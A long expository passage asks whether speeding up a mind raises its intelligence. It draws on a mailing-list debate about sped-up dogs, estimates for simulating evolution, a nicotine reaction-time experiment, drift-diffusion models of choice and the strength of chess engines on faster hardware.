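Even if the poodles were reliable, they would run the program slowly. If a poodle takes a second over each step, a millionfold speed-up gives a million steps a second, or about 86 billion a day. Yudkowsky estimates that a computer processor from 2013 gets through about $10^{14}$ successive events in a day, over a thousand times as many, so a desktop computer would run the program faster than the planet-sized computer simulating the twenty dogs.

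### Where the intelligence is

Finney didn't find the recipe a very interesting answer to Bostrom's question. Bostrom had assumed that a superintelligent program already existed, and anyone who had such a program would do better to run it on an ordinary computer. Finney wanted to know how difficult it would be to create the program. He also pointed out that even if the dogs ran it, they would have created a superintelligence without being one. He was pessimistic about slow human minds too, and had argued on the same list the year before that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought.

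Yudkowsky told Bostrom more bluntly that he was wrong "for much the same reason as Searle". The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. The person understands none of the messages, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In Yudkowsky's view, both men were looking for intelligence in whoever carries out the steps, but intelligence belongs to the program, whether a human, dog, robot or computer runs it.

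Sandberg reacted with mock horror to the return of the Chinese Room. He compared the dogs to neurons, which are not individually intelligent but make up a brain that is. The dog house also illustrates his distinction between more solutions and better ones. Running it a million times faster would only produce the same answers sooner. The quality of the answers depends on the program, so the same dogs working at the same speed would give worse answers if the tape held a worse program.

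Bostrom agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent. So the recipe doesn't show that a sped-up dog would itself be superintelligent, only that a mind can serve as a component of something much cleverer than itself. Some people have drawn a stronger conclusion from this about humans.

### The immortal mouse

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejects the worry that machines might one day think so well that humans would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that a thinking machine can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise these.

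If the ability to run any program were enough for human insight, dogs would have it too. Gwern observes in *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* that it is difficult to write a useful system that lacks this ability. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, Deutsch argues that human insight also requires a program that creates explanations, which he thinks humans have and animals do not. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest dodges trees it has never seen, but it does so with a sophisticated program from its genes, and another wolf would do the same in its place. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets out. It has no idea of making things temporarily worse to escape, although Deutsch thinks evolution could easily have supplied that trick if dogs' ancestors had needed it often.

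On this view, a sped-up dog never has a human insight, because it never explains anything. Deutsch guesses that someone could put a human mind's program into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, which resembles Vinge's proviso about rewiring the dog. If this view is right, a sped-up human with enough memory could eventually reach any explanation that any mind can reach, so there would be no strong superhumanity of the kind Vinge worries about.

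Yudkowsky had already argued against a position like this in 2013, though his target was a novel. In Greg Egan's *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so Egan's future has human-level minds on fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, but who is immortal, never gets bored, and has an endless paper tape. The person could simulate, by hand, a machine that simulates John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't, because the useful ways of encoding the ideas would be on the tape and not in the person's brain. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would be universal in the same sense, as most complex systems are.

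The person with the tape is a bigger problem for Deutsch than the mouse, which he would agree can't explain anything. Deutsch holds that, brain damage aside, people who fail at intellectual tasks lack software that they could acquire if they wanted it enough. Patel countered with a survey in which over a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a deficit so common couldn't be a hardware fault. Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed trait might lead different parents to treat both twins alike. That is possible, but neither of them could say what the trait was.

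Even if Deutsch is right about the software, a person who learns linear algebra has changed what they know, and thinking faster only reduces the time this takes. This is why Yudkowsky can accept that humans are universal and still write that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". A fast human would do a great deal of human-quality thinking, but speed wouldn't give them the ability to rewrite their own code and so create a suitable representation for each new problem.

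Neither of them can point to a clear example of an idea beyond every human. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human powers of abstraction, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. We could hardly imagine a technology that was beyond those powers.

In the 1997 discussion, Sullivan took a position between the two. He wrote that a dog won't discover general relativity because "its hardware is constrained", but that a person of normal or slightly above normal ability might. He blamed schools for much of the apparent difference between people, noting that he had learned calculus in eighth grade because his parents fought for it.

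### An algorithm on the back of an envelope

Finney complained that Bostrom had simply assumed the program. Bostrom replied with the hypothesis that a person of normal intelligence who knows basic programming could be taught in less than a week to program a superintelligence, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. The algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had done so because it would be too inefficient to be of practical use.

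On the same basis, he answered yes when Finney asked whether a person sped up a million times would be a superintelligence, provided the person was motivated, had learned a universal intelligence algorithm and somehow avoided going mad within a second from the slowness of the world. But learning the algorithm gives the person new knowledge, so the example involves more than a speed-up.

Sullivan thought we already had the algorithm, which is to try many things, keep whatever works best, and repeat. Evolution and immune systems work this way. He conceded that representing the candidates and selecting among them were the tricky parts. Bostrom saw that selection was a serious obstacle. A superfast computer would try out networks too quickly for humans to judge each one, so the program would need a formal test of intelligence. If the test were a fixed set of IQ questions, the search would find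 a network that answered those questions and was useless at anything else.

Finney wasn't persuaded even by an infinitely fast computer, because he couldn't work out what program to run on it first. One idea was to use Thomas Ray's *Tierra*, in which small programs reproduce and compete for survival. You could give short programs an advantage and wait for long ones to spread anyway, in the hope that only a clever program could survive despite being long. Finney expected a mess of parasites that would take years to study. It might contain human-level intelligences, but nobody would be able to pick them out.

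What both schemes lack is a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. (Language models that make many attempts at a problem and check them need one too.) A combination lock has a perfect verifier, since it opens only for the right combination. Suppose a lock has $n$ switches, each up or down, and someone tries the settings blindly. There are $2^n$ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work. A searcher who tries $v$ settings a second for $T$ seconds can search a lock of size

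$$n = \log_2(vT).$$

If the searcher runs $k$ times faster, this becomes $\log_2(vT) + \log_2 k$. For a millionfold speed-up, $\log_2 k$ is about 20. In a thousand years, a dog that tried one setting a second could try every setting of a lock with 34 switches, and a dog a million times faster could do the same for a lock with 54.

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Here is what a millionfold speed-up does for a searcher who could previously handle problems of size 100.

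| How the work grows with problem size $n$ | Largest problem after the speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to $n$ | 100,000,000 |
| In proportion to $n^2$ | 100,000 |
| In proportion to $n^3$ | 10,000 |
| Doubles with each added unit | about 120 |

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes a possible "intelligence fizzle", in which the interesting problems are like the last row and machines that try to improve themselves soon stall. He doesn't believe it, partly because it doesn't fit human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and he credits most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

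A better algorithm can avoid the doubling. If a badly made lock with 54 switches clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, anyone who listens for the clicks can open it in at most 54 moves. An ordinary dog using this method would beat the millionfold dog trying combinations without listening.

### Speeding up a breeding population

Natural selection is more like listening for clicks, because it keeps small improvements and builds on them. It produced human minds without any understanding of what it was doing, which makes it the best counterexample to the sped-up dog argument, as Allsop saw. Someone who wants human insights from dogs could speed up a whole breeding population and its surroundings, and let the dogs evolve.

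Clark described a version of this plan on the mailing list, a proposal of Drexler's that he had heard about secondhand. It would fill a simulated world with simple creatures that must solve problems to get food, let the better problem solvers leave more descendants, and run without intervention for a few hundred million simulated years. Drexler had reportedly calculated that $10^{38}$ machine instructions would be enough to simulate every brain from the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, up to the arrival of humans. He expected a factory-sized computer built with nanotechnology to execute them in about two years.

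Finney objected that brains become intelligent only by facing problems in their surroundings. Frogs, for example, need tongues and flies to catch. Going by volume, he thought that simulating bodies and habitats too might multiply the computation needed by ten thousand or a hundred thousand. Clark and Bostrom replied that brains are the most complex things we know of, so a tree or a river should take much less computation to simulate than its size suggests.

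Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a more careful estimate by counting neurons. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, that makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and they allowed another factor of ten for all other animals. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, a uniform speed-up of a billion, would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Drexler's figure is close to the bottom of this range, since $10^{31}$ operations a second for a year is about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations.

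The bottom of the range looks too low, however. The cheapest neuron model they mention costs roughly one operation per simulated second, and

$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons} \times 10^{9}\ \text{speed-up} \times 1 = 10^{34}.$$

Either way, the total was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed $10^{16}$ operations a second, and a century of improvement at the rate of the time would have multiplied that by about $10^{15}$.

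An engineer could do it with less computation. Much of natural selection went into things like the race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. An engineer could leave all that out and reward abstract reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they had no good way to choose between these figures. The saving comes entirely from the engineer's knowledge of what to leave out, not from speed.

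Our own existence also doesn't show that the plan would work. Bostrom had raised this problem on the mailing list, where he guessed that the universe has some $10^{18}$ habitable planets, of which only one is known to have produced intelligent life. With Shulman, he considered the possibility that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it nearly always did. If the odds were anything like that bad, speeding up a second run wouldn't help.

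They borrow an example, also about locks, from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. Suppose one of the locks would take a million years on average. In the rare runs that succeed, that lock still takes only about 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, much like the other hard ones, because otherwise the run would have failed. In the same way, the few billion years that evolution took to produce intelligent life on Earth may be a very poor guide to how long it would usually take.

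How far this undermines the plan depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. This multiplies your prior odds that observers evolve easily, rather than with difficulty, by $10^{1000}$. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find it objectionable to settle a question about biology almost without looking at any biology. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Every observer who evolved comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so you can't infer from that success how easy it was, and you need other evidence.

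Some of that evidence is encouraging. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. We could have existed even if none of these animals had become clever, so getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is probably not extraordinarily hard. The timing of our evolution also suggests that few of the steps leading to humans were hard, where a "hard" step is one that would usually take longer than the whole period for which a planet like Earth is habitable. If our ancestors had needed a great many hard steps, planets where intelligence evolved would tend to have very little habitable time left, but Earth probably has about a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were fewer than eight hard steps, and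 at most one in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

A population of dogs would start with most of this behind it, since dogs already have complex brains. Unfortunately, the evidence from octopuses and crows stops at about the same point. Only one lineage is known to have gone from clever animal to human, and a single hard step on that stretch could be enough to defeat a billionfold speed-up. (Humans may have prevented a second case by taking over the niche and wiping out their nearest rivals, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the stretch is hard.)

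Even if the plan worked, premise 2 of the dog argument would still hold, because speeding up the dogs would not make any individual dog in the population cleverer.

Deutsch considers a similar experiment with a population of ape-like programs, and says it would be the most immoral in history if it succeeded, because of the suffering along the way. He also doubts that insight would come soon after the right brains evolved. He says our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. At a billion times normal speed, 300,000 years of this would take less than three hours, but the suppression might never end. Deutsch says nobody knows how to prevent such a culture from evolving.

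## The nicotine experiment: speeding up human thought

Some drugs slightly shorten people's reaction times, so experimenters can test whether the same people also reason better when they take them. In 2018, psychologists at Heidelberg University published an experiment that did this with nicotine. Researchers had long known that people who score well on intelligence tests also tend to react quickly in tasks that need hardly any thought, and the psychologists wanted to explain why.

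### Quick reactions and high scores

*A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* (Coyle, 2017) describes a box of buttons that the American psychologist Arthur Jensen used to measure reactions. The person being tested holds down a home button, which has eight other buttons in a semicircle around it. When one of the eight lights up, the person lifts their finger and presses the lit button. Reaction time is the time from the light coming on until the finger lifts, and movement time is the time from then until the press. Reaction times predict intelligence scores better than movement times do, so the link between speed and intelligence isn't only due to fast hand movements. Reaction times are more strongly linked to intelligence scores when the choice is harder, for example when three buttons light up and the person has to press the one farthest from the other two.

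Schubert (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, pooled 19 studies with 3,767 people and found a moderate correlation of −0.28 between cognitive abilities and average response times. The correlation is negative because higher scorers take less time, and a perfect relationship would be −1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 8 per cent. The correlation is probably stronger in the whole population, because researchers often test university students, who mostly have high scores and so differ less from one another. According to The Psychologist, a review of such studies found an average of −0.22, while a representative sample of 55-year-olds gave −0.49.

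Most intelligence tests have a time limit, but this seems to explain only a little of their correlation with reaction time. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) gave 200 people a timed reasoning test and then had them press a key whenever a plus sign appeared in one, two or four rectangles. Reaction time and reasoning correlated at −0.42, and the correlation was only slightly weaker after a statistical adjustment for the time limit. After the adjustment, basic quickness, the part of reaction time that was the same however many rectangles there were, no longer predicted reasoning, but how much a person slowed down as the number of rectangles went up still did.

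*Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) describes the theory that many researchers built on these correlations. The tasks are so easy that everybody can do them without mistakes, so presumably everybody does them in the same way. On this view, people take different amounts of time because they run the same program on faster or slower processors, and a faster processor helps with every kind of thinking. This is a speed-up in the strict sense, and the theory implies that it makes people more intelligent. Critics replied that even a simple task requires people to balance speed against accuracy, so reaction times may reflect how well they do that.

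### Finishing before the memory fades

Jensen uses working memory to explain why a faster processor would help even on a test with no time limit. To multiply 47 by 6 in your head, you work out that 6 times 40 is 240, remember it while you work out that 6 times 7 is 42, and then add the two. If the second step takes too long, you forget the 240 before you can add it and have to start again.

In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), Jensen uses this idea to explain why some bright pupils understand mathematical principles but struggle with arithmetic problems. They haven't practised their number facts enough to recall them quickly, so they can't fit several steps into the time span of working memory. Here the speed comes from practice. Jensen admits that he can't tell from his correlations how much drilling number facts would improve a pupil's later mathematics, and that finding out would take a long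 experiment.

The idea is much older than Jensen. *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (Salthouse, 1996) traces it to a psychologist named Lemmon in 1927 and describes two ways slowness can impair thinking. First, the early steps of a task can take so long that there is no time to finish the later ones. Second, early results can fade before later ones are ready, so the mind never has all of them available together. In the second case, giving the person more time doesn't help, because the early results still fade. If Salthouse is right, speed can improve the quality of thought, which the sped-up dog argument seems to rule out.

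Jensen also proposed a more speculative theory about why people differ in speed, in which the readiness of neurons to fire rises and falls in waves. A signal that arrives at a peak gets through at once, but one that arrives in a trough is delayed, and the delay is longer in people with slower waves. Their fastest reactions would be nearly as fast as anyone's, but their slowest would be very slow. This fits what psychologists call the worst performance rule, that people's slowest responses correlate more strongly with intelligence than their fastest. In Schubert's meta-analysis, the correlation was −0.18 for the fastest responses and −0.33 for the slowest.

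Coyle prefers the simpler explanation that some people's attention lapses more often. A person whose mind wanders will have some very slow responses even if nothing in their brain is slow. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea of a faster processor, which ought to speed up people's fastest responses too.

### The experiment

All of this evidence was correlational and compared different people. In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues tried to change how fast each person thought. They gave 47 people nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

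The participants did a memory-scanning task, in which a person memorises a short list, sees one more item and indicates whether it was on the list. The researchers measured reaction times and also recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They looked at the delay before a wave called the P3, which psychologists associate with evaluating what one has just seen and updating memory. The participants also took intelligence tests. The team gave the statistics in a conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*:

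| Measure | Nicotine compared with placebo | $F(1,43)$ | $p$ | $\omega^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| Delay before the P3 wave | Shorter | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | No significant change | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

The $p$ value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when $p$ is below .05. The last column gives the estimated share of the variation that nicotine accounts for.

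Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that some structural property of the brain affects both. In *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (2020), Schubert and Frischkorn propose white matter, the long nerve fibres that connect the brain's regions, as one candidate. Thicker and better insulated fibres carry signals faster, and denser bundles carry more of them, so someone with good connections might be both quick and clever. A drug that alters the brain's chemistry for a few hours would not change these connections.

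### How much the result rules out

A $p$ value of .078 is weak evidence that nicotine does nothing to intelligence scores. The estimated effect on scores, .05, isn't much smaller than the .08 for reaction times, which the researchers counted as a success. The $F$ value implies that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in scores barely includes zero and extends to a little over twice the observed change.

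The abstracts leave out whether scores rose or fell on nicotine, and Schubert and Frischkorn write only that the extra speed did not translate into gains in intelligence. A rise would weakly support the speed theory, and a larger sample might confirm it. If scores fell, the experiment is stronger evidence against the theory than "no effect" suggests.

A rough calculation shows how large a gain to expect. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* reports benefits of 0.16 to 0.44 on six kinds of task, including response times in working memory tasks. These are standardised effect sizes, in which 1 means one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Suppose nicotine speeds people up by 0.3 standard deviations, and suppose that the entire correlation of −0.28 exists because speed causes intelligence. The expected gain is then

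$$0.3 \times 0.28 \times 15 \approx 1.3 \text{ IQ points},$$

since IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. Using the correlation of −0.49 raises this to 2.2 points. If the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, the average score of 47 people would have to move by about 2.4 points to count as significant. So the experiment could easily have missed a gain of the expected size.

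The nicotine experiment makes it unlikely that the speed of the brain's higher-order responses accounts for most of intelligence, but it provides little evidence about whether speed contributes a small part. Schubert (2017) had found in 122 people that this speed explained about 80 per cent of the variation in general intelligence, a correlation of about 0.9. If that relationship were causal, the speed-up from nicotine would add four IQ points, and 47 people would probably have been enough to detect it. The comparison isn't exact, because the 80 per cent came from several brain responses in three tasks and the nicotine result concerns one response in one task.

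The evidence that nicotine speeds up perception is mixed. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed*, found that people needed less time viewing a simple display to judge it after smoking a cigarette. But ScienceNordic describes a Danish study in which nicotine reduced the number of visual elements non-smokers took in per second from 70 to about 55. Signe Vangkilde, the psychologist who ran it, thought earlier researchers had been misled by asking people to answer as fast as possible. In Schubert's study, the P3 wave came earlier, which suggests that participants did more than press the button sooner. But nicotine also affects attention, so it does more than speed up thinking.

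Some evidence points the other way. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children and adolescents for years, in which better white matter seemed to increase processing speed, which seemed to increase working memory, which in turn seemed to improve reasoning. These studies are also correlational, but they raise a possibility that the nicotine experiment couldn't test. A child who thinks a little faster may learn a little more from every lesson, and this could add up over ten years even if thinking faster for one afternoon makes no difference.

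### Good solvers take longer over hard problems

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, examined the results of 1,176 adults on an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles that get progressively harder. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the remaining sixteen. The same people were faster on separate tests of simple processing speed. If clever people simply had faster brains, they should have finished the hard puzzles sooner too.

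The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reach more of the hard puzzles, which would raise their average time. Schirner and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing times on each puzzle separately. Guessing is harder to rule out. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers that weak solvers gave to hard puzzles must have been guesses, and guesses are quick.

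To find a mechanism, the researchers built a computer model of the brain for each of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's white matter, and was tuned until its regions became active together in the same pattern as in the person's real brain. The researchers then connected each model to a small decision circuit, in which one group of simulated neurons stands for option A and another for option B. Evidence for A excites the first group and suppresses the second. The groups compete until one wins, which determines the choice.

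When the inputs to the circuit were closely synchronised, the competition between groups lasted longer and the right option won more often. With less synchrony, one group tended to win early on little evidence. Deciding early helps on a simple speed test, but Schirner and colleagues think hard puzzles favour circuits that decide more slowly, because a solver has to keep the overall question open until the smaller questions inside it have answers.

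The simulations show that this could happen, but they are weaker evidence that it does. Across individual people, average connectivity between brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with time spent on the puzzles and 0.02 with general intelligence. The results that look strongest, such as a correlation of 0.77 between puzzle scores and the circuit's accuracy, come from averaging people into groups and from one example pair of brain regions. Of the 90 pairs tested, 19 gave a significant correlation with accuracy.

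*Faster ≠ Smarter* (2023), by Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues, reports a related finding from 514 Czech schoolchildren, aged ten on average, who played a computer game in which they balanced groups of sea creatures of different strengths. The game had 29 tasks and no time limit. The children spent longest on tasks that matched their ability, and less time on tasks that were far too easy or far too hard. In the statistical model, a task with five options matches a child's ability if the child has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, including lucky guesses. More able children also took longer to give wrong answers, at least on tasks of medium or high difficulty.

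The two studies don't quite agree, since Schirner's abler adults were slower when they were right and these abler children were slower when they were wrong. But in both, abler people kept working on problems where others stopped. That makes sense if their answers are still improving, while someone with no idea how to solve a puzzle has no reason to continue. A good solver with a faster brain would do the same amount of work on each problem and finish sooner.

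### What the drift rate measures

Response time is a poor measure of how fast a mind works, because it also depends on how long the person chooses to wait. Psychologists separate the two with the drift-diffusion model, which applies to quick choices between two options. In the model, evidence builds up from a starting point between two thresholds, one for each option, and the person responds when the total reaches either of them. In each short interval $\Delta t$, the total moves towards the correct threshold by $v\,\Delta t$ on average, plus a random amount with variance $s^2\,\Delta t$, where $v$ is the drift rate and $s^2$ is the amount of noise. The distance between the thresholds, $a$, represents caution. Another parameter covers the time spent seeing the stimulus and moving the finger.

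If the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds, the chance of a correct answer and the average time to decide are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{2s^2}\right).$$

The table starts from a person with $v = 1$, $a = 2$ and $s^2 = 1$, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.76 |
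| Drift rate doubled | 98% | 0.48 |
| Distance between thresholds doubled | 98% | 1.93 |
| Whole process at double speed | 88% | 0.38 |

More caution makes people more accurate but much slower, while a higher drift rate makes them both faster and more accurate. Running the whole process at double speed doubles both the drift and the noise. These cancel in the formula for $P$, so the person makes the same proportion of mistakes in half the time.

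Researchers often treat the drift rate as a measure of mental speed. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), for example, call it the speed of information uptake in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*. Drift rates predict intelligence much better than raw reaction times do, and Schubert and Frischkorn cite correlations of 0.60 to 0.90. This would be the best evidence that speed underlies intelligence if drift rate were speed. But as the table shows, a higher drift rate reduces errors, which a faster clock doesn't do.

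In *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different model, in which evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong one build up separately and race each other. Suppose one person gathers 3 units of evidence a second for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another gathers 5 and 3. The second person is faster overall, with an average of 4 instead of 2, but the gap between right and wrong is 2 for both. Weigard and colleagues call this gap efficiency. It reflects how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant information.

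They fitted both models to data from about 1,070 adults, more than 9,000 children aged nine or ten, and 226 people recruited online. The adults and children looked at a series of pictures and judged whether each one matched a target picture or, in a harder version, the picture two places earlier. The online group judged whether a display had more or fewer than 50 asterisks. Drift rate correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with efficiency and only 0.14 to 0.35 with overall speed. Efficiency explained between 5 and 21 per cent of the variation in the adults' and children's total scores on a set of cognitive tests, while overall speed explained less than 1 per cent.

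These results depend on the race model being roughly right, as Weigard and colleagues acknowledge, and the link between drift rate and efficiency was weakest in the asterisk task. Mashburn (2023) also discusses an analysis in which control of attention predicted reasoning but processing speed did not, and a similar study by other researchers that reached the opposite conclusion. Still, the finding suggests an explanation for the nicotine result. Some psychologists interpret overall speed in the race model as urgency or arousal. If nicotine made people more aroused but no better at telling relevant from irrelevant information, they would respond sooner but reason no better. Fitting the race model to the nicotine data could test this.

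### Speed relative to forgetting

This leaves Salthouse's juggler, for whom speed does improve the quality of thought. *For whom the bell tolls*, a paper on how the brain maintains visual memories, has a model that makes the idea precise. Attention moves from one remembered item to the next and refreshes each in turn, and an item disappears if attention doesn't return in time. If attention refreshes $r$ items a second and an unrefreshed item lasts $\tau$ seconds, the number of items a person can hold is

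$$N = r\tau.$$

With 6 to 10 refreshes a second and items that last 0.45 seconds, this gives roughly three to five items, which is close to what experiments find.

Now make attention $k$ times faster and leave forgetting as it was. The person can hold $kr\tau$ items, or $k$ times as many, and can solve problems that they couldn't solve before at any length of time. But if the whole brain runs $k$ times faster, items also fade $k$ times sooner:

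$$N = (kr)\left(\frac{\tau}{k}\right) = r\tau.$$

The person holds as many items as before and loses track at the same step of the same sum, so Salthouse's theory doesn't contradict the sped-up dog argument. Speeding up one process but not another changes how the mind's parts work together, which is a change of design even though only speed has changed.

Ageing is close to a natural experiment on the first case, in reverse. Salthouse reports that people process information more slowly as they get older, but forget at much the same rate in continuous memory tasks. He also found that adjusting statistically for speed removes much of the difference in working memory between younger and older adults. The formula predicts this if $r$ falls and $\tau$ stays the same, though an ageing brain also changes in many other ways.

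*Clocking the Mind* includes a graph of further evidence, which compares kinds of material instead of people. For digits, colours, letters, words, shapes and two other kinds of item, it plots the time people need to scan each item in memory against the reciprocal of the number they can hold (one divided by that number). Plotted this way, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line:

$$\text{milliseconds per item} = \frac{243}{\text{number held}} + 3.$$

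People take about 38 milliseconds to go through each item in memory when the material is a kind they can hold seven items of, and about 64 milliseconds when they can hold only four. In both cases, going through everything in memory takes around a quarter of a second, as if whatever doesn't fit into that time is lost. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* calls this idea enticing but says it still lacks strong tests.

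A brain that ran faster throughout could be worse off in a world that still ran at normal speed. At ten times normal speed, an item in memory that used to last 0.45 seconds would last 0.045 seconds of clock time. A spoken word takes several times longer than that, so the listener would have to keep refreshing the first sound while waiting for the last. A uniform speed-up avoids this problem because the speaker talks faster too.

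Read and colleagues estimated that chimpanzees hold about two items in working memory and adult humans about seven. If the refreshing model applied to both, a chimpanzee whose attention moved three and a half times faster, but who forgot at the same rate as before, would hold as many items as a person. Speeding up its whole brain by the same factor would leave it with two items, because it would also forget faster. With only its attention sped up, the chimpanzee could presumably keep the anvil, the nut and the hammer in mind together, which Read and colleagues think some chimpanzees can't do. It would still have to learn words and numbers from somebody.

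## Old chess programs on fast computers

The effect of speed alone is easier to test in chess programs than in brains. Nobody can speed up a brain without changing something else about it, and nicotine certainly changes more than speed. But anyone can run a chess program from the 1990s on a modern computer, where it has the same design and knowledge of chess but runs hundreds of times faster, and see how much better it plays. The program also doesn't have to wait for new facts, as the sped-up dog did in a slow world, because everything a player needs to know about the position is on the board.

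### How a chess program uses its time

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches, as Thompson, Ge and Manso explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). A crude scoring rule adds up the values of the program's pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the total for the opponent's pieces. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will pick its best move.

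Searching further ahead corrects mistakes in the scoring. Suppose the program can take a pawn with its queen. A one-move search scores this as a gain of 1, but a two-move search includes the opponent taking the queen, which brings the total to −8. But the number of positions to score grows quickly with depth. With ten possible moves at every turn, there are 10,000 after four plies (a ply is one move by one player) and a million after six.

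In the early days of computing, Alan Turing wrote a chess program that looked only two moves ahead. Working through it by hand took him 15 to 30 minutes a move, while a computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds. The sped-up dog argument holds for this program. The computer is at least 180,000 times faster, but it would choose the same moves, because the program looks only two moves ahead on any machine.

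Later programs use iterative deepening. They search one ply ahead, then start again and search two, then three, and when time runs out they play the best move found so far. Starting again adds little work because the deepest search is much larger than the others. With ten possible moves each turn, the shallower searches together add only about 11 per cent. Iterative deepening makes a chess program an anytime algorithm of the kind Hutter described, so doubling the computer's speed has the same effect as doubling the thinking time. Most experimenters change the time because it's cheaper.

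### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points means 76, 400 means 91 and 700 means 98. Experimenters use the formula in reverse, playing a long match and working out $d$ from the score.

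Only differences between ratings mean anything, and they depend on who plays whom. When version 13 of Stockfish, a leading free program, plays version 3, the gap is 631 points. In a rating list where both play many other programs, it is 379. hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, concluded that matches between versions of the same program inflate the difference. ("Engine" is the usual word for the part of a chess program that chooses the moves.)

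### What a doubling is worth

Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, made the first well-known measurements in the early 1980s by having Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points in his first experiment and 217 in a second, which he ran with Joe Condon. If searching one ply deeper took about 5.5 times as long, as people assumed for programs of that period, doubling the speed added 90 to 100 points.

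Belle had special hardware for handling positions. At the 1980 world championship it tied with Chaos, a program that searched more selectively, and then won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

But Thompson's matches were only 20 games long. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that experimenters need at least 1,000 games per match to tell whether the gain shrinks with depth. By his method, a score of 15 out of 20 suggests a lead of 191 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to nearly 480. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 gained 169 points, while searching 12 instead of 11 gained only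 84. The deeper searcher lost about one game in ten at every depth, but it won less often and drew more often as the depth increased.

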